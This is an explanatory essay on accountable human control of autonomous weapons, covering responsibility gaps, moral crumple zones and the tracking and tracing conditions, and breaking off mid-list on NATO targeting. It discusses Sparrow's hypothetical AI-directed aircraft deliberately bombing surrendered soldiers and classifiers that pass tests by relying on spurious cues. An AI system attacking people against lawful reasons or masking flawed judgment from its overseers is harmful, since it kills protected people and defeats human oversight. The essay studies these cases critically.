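# Tracking and tracing: two conditions for accountable control of autonomous weapons

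## Why a human in the loop does not settle who is responsible

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. If it kills the wrong people, it may be hard to say who should answer for the deaths. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven thought the common reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop" was far too weak. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for the kind of control that keeps humans morally responsible for what a system does. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and understands that they are answerable for it (tracing). Both conditions address worries about responsibility that philosophers,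 campaigners and diplomats had been raising since 2004.

### The weapons and the law

Some weapons of this kind have been in service for years. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and attacks without a person approving the specific target. Military writers usually describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the attack. A human on the loop supervises and can call the attack off. With the human out of the loop, the weapon runs without human approval or supervision.

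A commander can launch such a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by the British NGO Article 36, describes sensor-fused artillery shells. The commander chooses a search area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then search for anything that fits a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. That match could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, since their engines are also warm.

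Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, matter most here, and they apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other weapon. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

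A weapon that recognised objects correctly could still break the rules of distinction and proportionality. The same building can be a lawful target one day and a civilian object the next. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no formula for how much civilian harm is too much. The British Ministry of Defence's doctrine described applying the two rules as a problem that would be difficult for a machine to solve, which suggests that it has a solution. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the NGO Article 36, criticised this description. It argued that weighing lives against military advantage takes a moral judgment, which a human being is expected to make under the law.

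### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems someone should answer for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*, using civilian machines as examples. He began with the principle, which most people accept, that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

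For ordinary devices, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses those records to choose later routes. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the bad choice drew on data the rover collected after it landed. More careful programming would not remove the problem, because a machine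 that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to learn. A supervisor cannot always step in either, because the machine may have better information or work too fast for anyone to follow. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic. Otherwise it has to face harms over which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

A space agency can absorb the loss of a rover, but the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thought the problem was much more serious in war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the people it kills. In his view, this is the least respect an army owes its enemies, and their grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have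 laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and its orders were clear, so he asked whom a court should try.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can, by definition, make choices its makers did not foresee. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander who sent the weapon into action seems a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell does not choose where it lands. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argued, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but punishing a machine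 is meaningless unless it can suffer.

Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who is autonomous enough to escape the commander's control but not enough to be held responsible. He concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who will take the blame.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap requires only that nobody could predict what the machine would do. Sparrow conceded that if autonomy means only unpredictability, the comparison with artillery may be close enough for the commander to stay responsible. He saw a gap only when a machine is in some real sense making its own decisions, and he did not think existing weapons had reached that point. A reader who doubts that machines will ever have ends of their own can therefore reject Sparrow's argument but would still need to answer Matthias's.

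Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to allocate responsibility among many people. This seems partly right, and it is a good reason to look beyond the programmer and the commander. But each person who is given a share of the responsibility also needs matching control and knowledge, which a hierarchy does not guarantee. Lawyers face a similar difficulty. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that an autonomous cyber weapon cannot form criminal intent, while a commander who authorised the operation beforehand can disclaim knowledge of what the weapon went on to do.

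The obvious remedy is to require a person to approve every attack. Sparrow accepted that this would work for a while, but he expected the practice to erode as combat became faster and enemies learned to cut the radio links. He also saw that responsibility can remain unclear even when a person approves the attack. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile, it is not obvious that the pilot is responsible for the mistake, even though the pilot made the final decision.

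### How "meaningful human control" reached the United Nations

British ministers had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. The defence ministry's 2011 doctrine note was hard to reconcile with that promise. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as legal so long as the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

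In April 2013 the NGO Article 36 asked the government to explain what its promise of human control meant. Someone always sets some parameters for a mission, so a commitment to "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. Article 36 called for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack and listed some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

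That November the NGO put the phrase before delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. In the same year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's member states agreed to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons, which began the talks that led to the draft rules of 2026. UNIDIR reported that at the meeting, in May 2014, many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work.

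The idea of meaningful human control needed more work because nobody had defined it. People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. They also understood control in ways that would permit very different weapons. Some thought it meant an operator who makes every critical decision, while others thought a reliable and predictable design could be enough, with nobody in the loop.

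Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Their own example shows how much room there was for disagreement. They took it as given that a pilot who relies entirely on sensors and processors to fire at an enemy beyond visual range has meaningful control, but Sparrow had doubts about nearly the same pilot.

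UNIDIR did not think the vagueness of "meaningful human control" disqualified the term, since humanitarian law already contains undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair reply for diplomats, because courts and armies can work out what a vague term means over several decades, but an engineer needs a specification before the weapon exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took up this problem, arguing that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control and so could not tell which regulations or design guidelines followed from it. States later endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but this did not supply such a theory, and Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further.

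### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame. In practice, people tend to blame someone anyway, often whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

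One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the clogged pipe that led to the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

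The rules for a machine can build in this outcome. Regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as functioning correctly so long as it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilots then fail to cope, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, they are the only component left that can have malfunctioned. The Air France pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, and Elish does not claim that the operators in her cases did nothing wrong. She objects that they were blamed out of proportion to their control, while designers, managers and regulators largely escaped blame.

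Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to software before the accidents became public. Elish's evidence is a handful of civilian accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. None of her cases involves a weapon, though the mechanism is easy enough to imagine in a military setting.

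A moral crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person, whereas the responsibility gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow leaves nobody to blame. A careless attempt to close the gap produces a crumple zone. A military can close any gap on paper by declaring the operator accountable for each attack, but if the operator cannot see or change what matters, the declaration only determines in advance who will be punished. Article 36's demand for accountability would have this effect in any force that adopted it but neglected the demand for information. Matthias and Sparrow both warned that it would be unjust to blame people for machines they could not control.

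### What the person in the loop may lack

As an example of worthless control, the Article 36 memo describes a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. This person is in the loop, since no attack happens without them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe what such control can lack.

A human in the loop may have little influence over the parts of the process that matter. For example, an operator may be able to stop a launch but have no say over how the software classifies an aircraft, and the moral error may lie in that classification. The operator may also lack information, or have no real option except to approve. Sparrow also expected that in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, the moment for a decision would pass before a human could make one.

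Even an operator whose deliberate act causes an attack may be psychologically unable to respond well to the situation, or may misunderstand what the system can do. An operator who wrongly believes that a weapon can tell an airliner from a fighter jet will approve its proposals with unwarranted confidence.

These deficits matter legally because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some other forms of liability require little more than that a person caused the harm. A government that wants a human to be responsible can therefore put one in the loop and still find, after a disaster, that convicting that person would be unfair and that a court will not do it.

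Scholars disagree about whether a person must be present at the moment of attack. Some insist on an operator who makes a decision close in time to each attack, while others think proper planning under existing NATO targeting procedures can be enough. The artillery shell gives the second view some support, because a commander who picks a small area, knows what is in it and limits the search to a short time arguably controls the attack better than the person with the button, even though nobody approves the final target.

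So it makes more sense to ask what the people involved can know and change than to count them. Tracking and tracing are an attempt to specify this precisely enough for designers to use. To test the two conditions in any particular case, we can ask whether designers could have used them to see what to change, and whether applying them would have kept the blame from falling on the operators by default.

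## Tracking: whether the weapon responds to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their two conditions on a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. People have what Fischer and Ravizza call "guidance control" over an action if the process that led them to act responds to reasons and is their own. Tracking adapts the requirement about reasons, and tracing adapts the one about ownership.

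### Responding to reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists, including Fischer and Ravizza, think they can. Libertarians base responsibility on a special human power to escape such causes, and sceptics think nobody is ever responsible for anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven preferred compatibilism because it allows for delegation. If responsibility depended on a power that machines lack, handing any decision to a machine might remove responsibility for that decision. A compatibilist can instead assess responsibility by looking at how the decision comes about.

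Fischer and Ravizza call the process behind an action its "mechanism". For the person to be responsible, the mechanism must lead them to recognise strong reasons to act or refrain, and to act on those reasons, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic may know that they should help someone in the street, yet be unable to step outside. Almost no reason would be strong enough to get them out, so they are not responsible for staying indoors. Drug addiction and some brain lesions excuse people on the same grounds.

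This test depends on what the mechanism would do in situations that may never arise. Similarly, a smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire can still be a good alarm, because it would sound if there were smoke.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a mechanism inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to everything through which people act, including the weapon, its operators and the screens they look at. So the whole arrangement has to respond to reasons, and a limited machine may be acceptable if the people around it make up for its limits. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Giving cyclists separate lanes could keep the car under meaningful human control, because it would never meet a cyclist. An army could likewise confine a crude weapon to places where the distinctions it cannot make do not matter.

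### Knowing whether children are present

Responding to a reason requires getting the facts right, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Robert Nozick, who proposed a new account of knowledge in 1981. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but a justified belief can be true by luck. Suppose you are watching Federer lead Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see him serving for the match, switch off, and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and justified, but it was not knowledge.

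Nozick's diagnosis was that you would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For a person S to know a proposition P, he required that:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The Wimbledon viewer fails condition 3. Nozick said a belief that meets all four conditions "tracks" the truth, much as the mercury in a thermometer tracks a room's temperature.

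Now suppose a commander relies on some method, perhaps a drone's camera and its software, to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks this fact if two conditionals hold:

- If children were not present and the commander used the method, it would not indicate that they were.
- If children were present and the commander used the method, it would indicate that they were.

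The method must not raise false alarms or miss children who are there. These errors have very different consequences, since a false alarm may prevent a lawful attack, while a miss may lead to a child's death.

Nozick's conditionals concern what the detector would do if a child came near. In elementary logic, by contrast, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. In that sense, "If children are present, the detector reports them" is true of a detector with a cut cable, as long as no child ever comes near it. A long record of attacks without a dead child may be equally uninformative.

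Tracking also requires more than a good test score. If children are present at one attack in ten, a detector that never reports children will be right 90 per cent of the time and raise no false alarms, but it will miss every child. Counting the misses separately would reveal this failure. The problem is harder when the test cases resemble the training cases in some accidental way.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

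A program can score well on a test by relying on accidental clues, as *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) demonstrates. The researchers trained a program to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contained accidental clues, such as header information and the names of frequent authors, so they trained a second copy of the program on posts with many of these clues removed. On test posts from the original collection, the first program scored 94.0 per cent and the second 88.6. On web pages about the same two subjects, where the accidental clues were no help, the first scored 57.3 per cent, little better than chance, and the second 69.0. Someone choosing by the original test would therefore have picked the program that did worse on the web pages.

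Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with another experiment from the same paper, in which a program sorts photographs of wolves from those of huskies. The program labels an animal a wolf if there is snow in the background and a husky if there is not, so it succeeds only when the wolves stand in snow and the huskies do not. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to label both correctly across a great variety of backgrounds, including grass and snow.

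They describe the program as classifying new pictures "unfailingly". Ribeiro and colleagues had in fact made it bad on purpose, by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of the program's answers to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the program had labelled one husky on snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students still trusted the program to work in the real world, and fewer than half suggested that it might be using the snow. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had driven the answer, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

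The experiment is weak evidence that explanations would help a military operator, because the sample is small and snow is easy to spot. It is better evidence that trained people can look at a program's answers, including its mistakes, and not notice that it is tracking the wrong property.

A better-known story illustrates the same point with weapons. An army supposedly trained a program to find tanks in photographs, then found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a version of it, which they qualify with "allegedly". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collected versions going back to 1992, found no original source and concluded that the story as people usually tell it is a myth. Depending on the version, the accidental clue is the weather, the time of day, or the way a laboratory developed the film.

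The snow example shows why designers should identify whatever usually accompanies the target and test the weapon on cases where only one of the two is present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss the sensor-fused shells that Article 36 described, but those shells would fail this test quickly because they track warm engines rather than military vehicles.

### Facts, reasons and a missing threshold

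Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires "dual tracking": the system must track both the morally relevant facts and the moral reasons of the relevant people, and act on those reasons. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children, the reasons for and against attacking would change, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

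A weapon can pass one half of this test and fail the other. Sparrow's imagined aircraft, which bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, may detect the surrender and attack anyway. A weapon that always followed its orders but had poor sensors could attack the same soldiers because it failed to detect their surrender.

Whether a system meets the tracking condition also depends on what the humans know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the aircraft has. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error but not for a new crew that doesn't, even though the instrument is the same. A designer therefore cannot establish that a weapon meets the condition by examining the weapon alone.

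The full statement of the condition adds that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human moral reasons, however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect. So the weapon must respond in the right way, and someone must be able to show that it does.

Read strictly, Nozick's conditionals would rule out any system that ever responds wrongly, including every system based on machine learning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by allowing "a reasonable threshold" of reliability, which depends on the system's purpose. A care robot, for instance, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They do not say what the threshold for a weapon should be or how to determine it.

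This is a serious omission. Suppose again that children are present at one attack in ten. A detector misses them 2 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the targets where there are none. Over a thousand attacks, it will miss children twice and stop 45 attacks where none are present. Adjusting the detector to catch one of those two cases might double the number of false alarms. An engineer can calculate how many more false alarms result from avoiding each miss, but whether the weapon "tracks" the presence of children depends on how many are acceptable, which is the moral question the condition was supposed to help answer.

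In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought it clear that the robots of the time could not follow the reasoning that humanitarian law requires, or tell civilians from civilians who seemed to have joined an armed resistance. A robot allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would therefore be outside meaningful human control. They left open the possibility that later robots could meet the tracking condition.

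### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking as responsiveness to human reasons, which need not be the commander's. They may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if it sometimes goes against its operator, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else along the chain. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that a public authority has made, even if its passenger disagrees with them. Similarly, a weapon that did not strike a hospital on a protected list would not be out of control merely because its operator had ordered the strike.

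In principle, this helps keep blame off the operator. If the weapon was supposed to respond to the reasons of legislators who ratified a treaty, but its designers never gave it the means to do so, the failure happened long before the operator was involved.

So many people's reasons might count under the tracking condition that a weapon's defenders can nearly always find someone whose reasons it followed. The definition is limited to "relevant" reasons, but it doesn't specify which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system ought to follow. Later researchers have tried to order the competing reasons, from an operator's immediate intentions to a society's more distant aims.

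### The commander who wants an unlawful attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their account to a difficult case. A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. She uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and she gains it. They conclude that the attack meets both conditions. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and to the features of the environment that she cares about. She has deliberately carried out an unlawful attack and is clearly culpable.

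Control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable. A murderer with a rifle, for example, also has excellent control over the weapon. If a theory denied that the commander had control, she could use it as an excuse.

Still, the verdict on tracking fits poorly with the wording of the condition. The condition requires responsiveness to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", and the lives of nearby civilians are surely among them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven get the verdict they want only if "relevant" means something like "relevant to the person in charge".

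The result of the test also depends on what counts as the "system". If the commander had wanted to spare the civilians, the weapon would have behaved the same way, since it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. She could only have left it unused or sent it somewhere else. So the case passes if the system includes her decision to launch, and fails if the system is the weapon alone. This is a poor result for a designer, because the same indiscriminate weapon might pass or fail depending on who buys it.

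### Which kind of reason

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase "tracking reasons" is ambiguous because it could refer to either of two kinds of reasons that philosophers distinguish, motivating and normative. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and on an influential view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

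The difference between motivating and normative reasons can matter much more with a weapon. Suppose a commander wants to strike a lorry because she believes it is carrying ammunition, but it is carrying bread. A weapon that tracked her motivating reasons would destroy the lorry, while one that tracked normative reasons would leave it alone.

Veluwenkamp found that researchers trying to make the tracking condition usable mostly wrote about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. He thinks this is a mistake, and he draws on Fischer and Ravizza to argue why. A drug addict has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide one, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. If acting on motivating reasons were enough for control, addicts and people under hypnosis would have it too. A theory of meaningful human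 control that relies on Fischer and Ravizza for its plausibility must therefore require systems to track normative reasons.

This argument seems right, but it makes it harder to use tracking to find out who is responsible. Some normative reasons apply to a particular person, as when I should visit a woman because she is my mother. Others are "agent-neutral", meaning they apply to everyone alike. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If the reason to spare a village applies equally to the operator, the designer and the defence minister, we cannot tell which of them was in control from the fact that the weapon tracked that reason.

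Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, but this would contradict many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. The third solution, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible for the outcome.

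This division of labour would make tracking more useful to designers. Veluwenkamp does not discuss the unlawful commander, but on his reading her weapon fails the tracking condition regardless of her intentions, because it cannot respond to the presence of civilians. She is still responsible, because she understood the weapon and knew that others would hold her to account.

This creates a tension in the theory. If tracking is necessary for meaningful human control, and responsibility requires meaningful human control, then a commander should not be responsible when her weapon fails to track. One way to avoid this conclusion is to require only a capacity to respond to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza do. A sane but ruthless officer has this capacity, even though she chooses to ignore the reasons she recognizes. The commander and her weapon, taken together, could have responded to the civilians'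 presence, because she could have held fire. She therefore remains responsible, but the indiscriminate weapon would also pass the tracking condition, so designers would still need a separate test for the weapon itself.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) replies to Veluwenkamp with the example of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. The normative reasons are against the trip, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. If so, a system should sometimes do what people want even when they want something bad. Veluwenkamp could answer that respect for people's choices is itself a normative reason. The example also applies poorly to weapons, because a commander has no comparable claim to have her bad choices respected when they would kill other people.

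Another of Kozlovski's objections is harder to answer. A system that tracks reasons must identify them, weigh them and act on the result, but good reasons often fail to single out one best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal. In Kozlovski's military example, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages could reasonably negotiate or punish the mutineers. Giving each consideration a numerical weight would produce an answer, but only by inventing precision that the reasons don't have.

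Proportionality, which has no formula, looks like a case of this kind. A weapon that has to act will apply whatever weights its designers gave it. Kozlovski mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. He notes that nobody has yet worked this idea into the theory of meaningful human control. A commander could perhaps make such a commitment before launch by setting a limit on the risk the weapon may pose to civilians, but she would have to do so without seeing the people affected.

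## Tracing: whether someone understood the weapon and their own responsibility

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be too drunk at that moment to respond to reasons. We blame her anyway, because she was sober when she started drinking and knew she would be driving home. Philosophers say that her responsibility "traces" back to that earlier choice. Tracing can also clear the driver. If someone else drugged her tea or tampered with her brakes, the responsibility traces back to that person instead.

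Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their second condition on this idea. If Veluwenkamp is right that tracking should not assign responsibility, tracing alone must assign it. The drunk driver is one person at two different times, but a weapon involves many people, some of whom never meet, and machines that act between them. Another of their examples is closer to this: a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner for execution and will have them all shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces to the captain, who set up the dilemma, and not to Jim. An operator whose screen offers only bad options is in something like Jim's position.

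### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control has an ownership condition: the mechanism that leads to an action must be the agent's own. People who act because of brainwashing, indoctrination or subliminal persuasion may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. To own a mechanism, the agent must have "taken responsibility" for it, which has three parts:

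1. She sees that her decisions have effects in the world.
2. She sees that others may have moral reactions to her, such as blame, because of those effects.
3. She bases both of these views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Suppose someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the coin is random and that she chose to rely on it, so she cannot blame the coin for the result. "Taking responsibility" here means only having certain well-founded beliefs about oneself, not making a public declaration.

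### The two clauses

The tracing condition of 2018 requires that a system's actions be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or interacts with the system. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it must meet both of these clauses:

- (a) The person "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
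- (b) The person also understands, or is in the position to understand, that other people "may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" in view of the system's effects and the person's own role.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, anywhere in the chain from design to use, who understands the weapon and their own responsibility for it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the moral burden should stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. A software engineer with no battlefield experience could also satisfy the tracing condition.

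Neither clause requires anyone to formally accept responsibility, so an engineer who has signed nothing may meet both. A commander who has signed for a weapon may still fail clause (a) if she misunderstands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even a strict legal duty may not be enough if commanders do not see the weapon's actions as their own.

Because the condition requires only that people be "in the position to understand", they cannot escape responsibility through laziness. A commander who skips the training course still had the chance to learn what the weapon does. But the condition sets no standard for how good that chance has to be. An officer with one night to read a thousand-page manual is in a position to understand the weapon only nominally, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

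Clause (b) also requires that the blame be "legitimate". An army could tell its operators that it will punish them for whatever the weapon does, and they would then know that others will blame them, but this would satisfy the clause only if the blame were fair. To apply the clause, we must therefore already know whom it would be fair to blame, which the condition was supposed to help us find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that fairness depends partly on the duties that law and custom attach to each role. That helps when the roles are clear, but with a new weapon they often are not.

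Neither clause includes Fischer and Ravizza's third part, about evidence. The word "understand" may cover most of it, since a commander who believes a misleading brochure does not understand the weapon. But a commander who guessed the weapon's limits correctly would be more like the Wimbledon viewer, who was right about Federer by luck.

### The duty to check

Van den Hoven earlier wrote about pilots who rely on collision-avoidance systems. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate to steer them apart. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system. They can override it, and airlines have policies about when they should, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden the other aircraft's system.

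A pilot may have little real choice by the time of the emergency, so his duty starts earlier. Before he enters the cockpit, he should check, or have someone check for him, whether it will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check.

No pilot can check everything, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrators, who have a "second-order" responsibility to make it possible for him to meet his own. If they fail and he is not at fault, the responsibility traces to them. Designers therefore have a matching duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

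This duty would place specific demands on weapon designers. Suppose a sensor-fused shell attacks the first warm engine that matches its stored description. A commander needs to know which civilian vehicles also match so that she can check for them in the area. If the manufacturer keeps this secret, she cannot check, and the manufacturer should bear much of the responsibility if the shell destroys a school bus.

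The comparison with pilots is less convincing for low-ranking soldiers, because a duty to check protects people only if they can act on what they find. An airline pilot who distrusts the cockpit can refuse to fly, but a conscript at a console who discovers a defect may still have to obey orders.

### When programmers and commanders each know half

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it. The programmers satisfy only clause (a), and the commanders satisfy only clause (b). Since no single person satisfies both, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility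 gap.

This example does not quite fit the wording of the condition. Clause (b) requires only that a person be *in the position* to understand that others may fairly blame them, and programmers who know exactly how a weapon fails could surely work this out. On a literal reading, the programmers therefore meet the condition and there is no gap. The example works only if the condition requires the person to actually be aware of being answerable, but then a programmer could avoid responsibility by never thinking about it.

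One solution is to look at what the institution did. If the programmers learned from their contract and training that the weapon's use was purely the customer's business, they were arguably in no position to see themselves as answerable. But if a supervisor had told them plainly that they would have to answer for any failure to warn commanders, they would have been able to see themselves as answerable, whether or not they felt responsible.

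On either reading of the example, designers and armies can teach the commanders what the programmers know, or make the programmers answerable for passing on warnings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as part of design, which must cover training, licensing and the division of tasks as well as the machine and its surroundings. This takes psychological research, because people do not always do what a procedure requires. For instance, the makers of a driver-assistance system need to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to take over when the car signals them to.

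### How close to the attack a human must be

If one informed person anywhere in the chain is enough, that person may have finished their work long before the weapon kills anyone. The philosopher Peter Asaro would not accept this, since his *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) proposed a treaty requiring an informed and considered human decision before lives are taken "in each and every use of force". The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell similarly argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that humans must make "near-time" lethal decisions.

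Asaro thinks a human must not only be in the loop but also have training, good information and time to deliberate, and be accountable for the decision. We hold people less responsible for decisions they make in a rush or without the facts, so Asaro considers it irresponsible to design systems that make such decisions more likely. He also thinks it is unethical in itself to intentionally design a system with no accountable agent.

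Mark Roorda thinks that good planning can be enough. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, points out that humanitarian law does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. It requires people to make decisions whose effects are lawful. NATO's procedure has six phases, in which the staff:

1. analyse the commander's goals;
2. develop, validate and prioritise targets;
3. analyse which weapons and methods are suitable;
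4. assign them to targets;
5. plan and carry out the mission;
6. assess the results.

For Roorda, the central decision is the last one through which a human can influence the violent effects. A sniper makes it by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that people can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. With a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, before the platform has found any.

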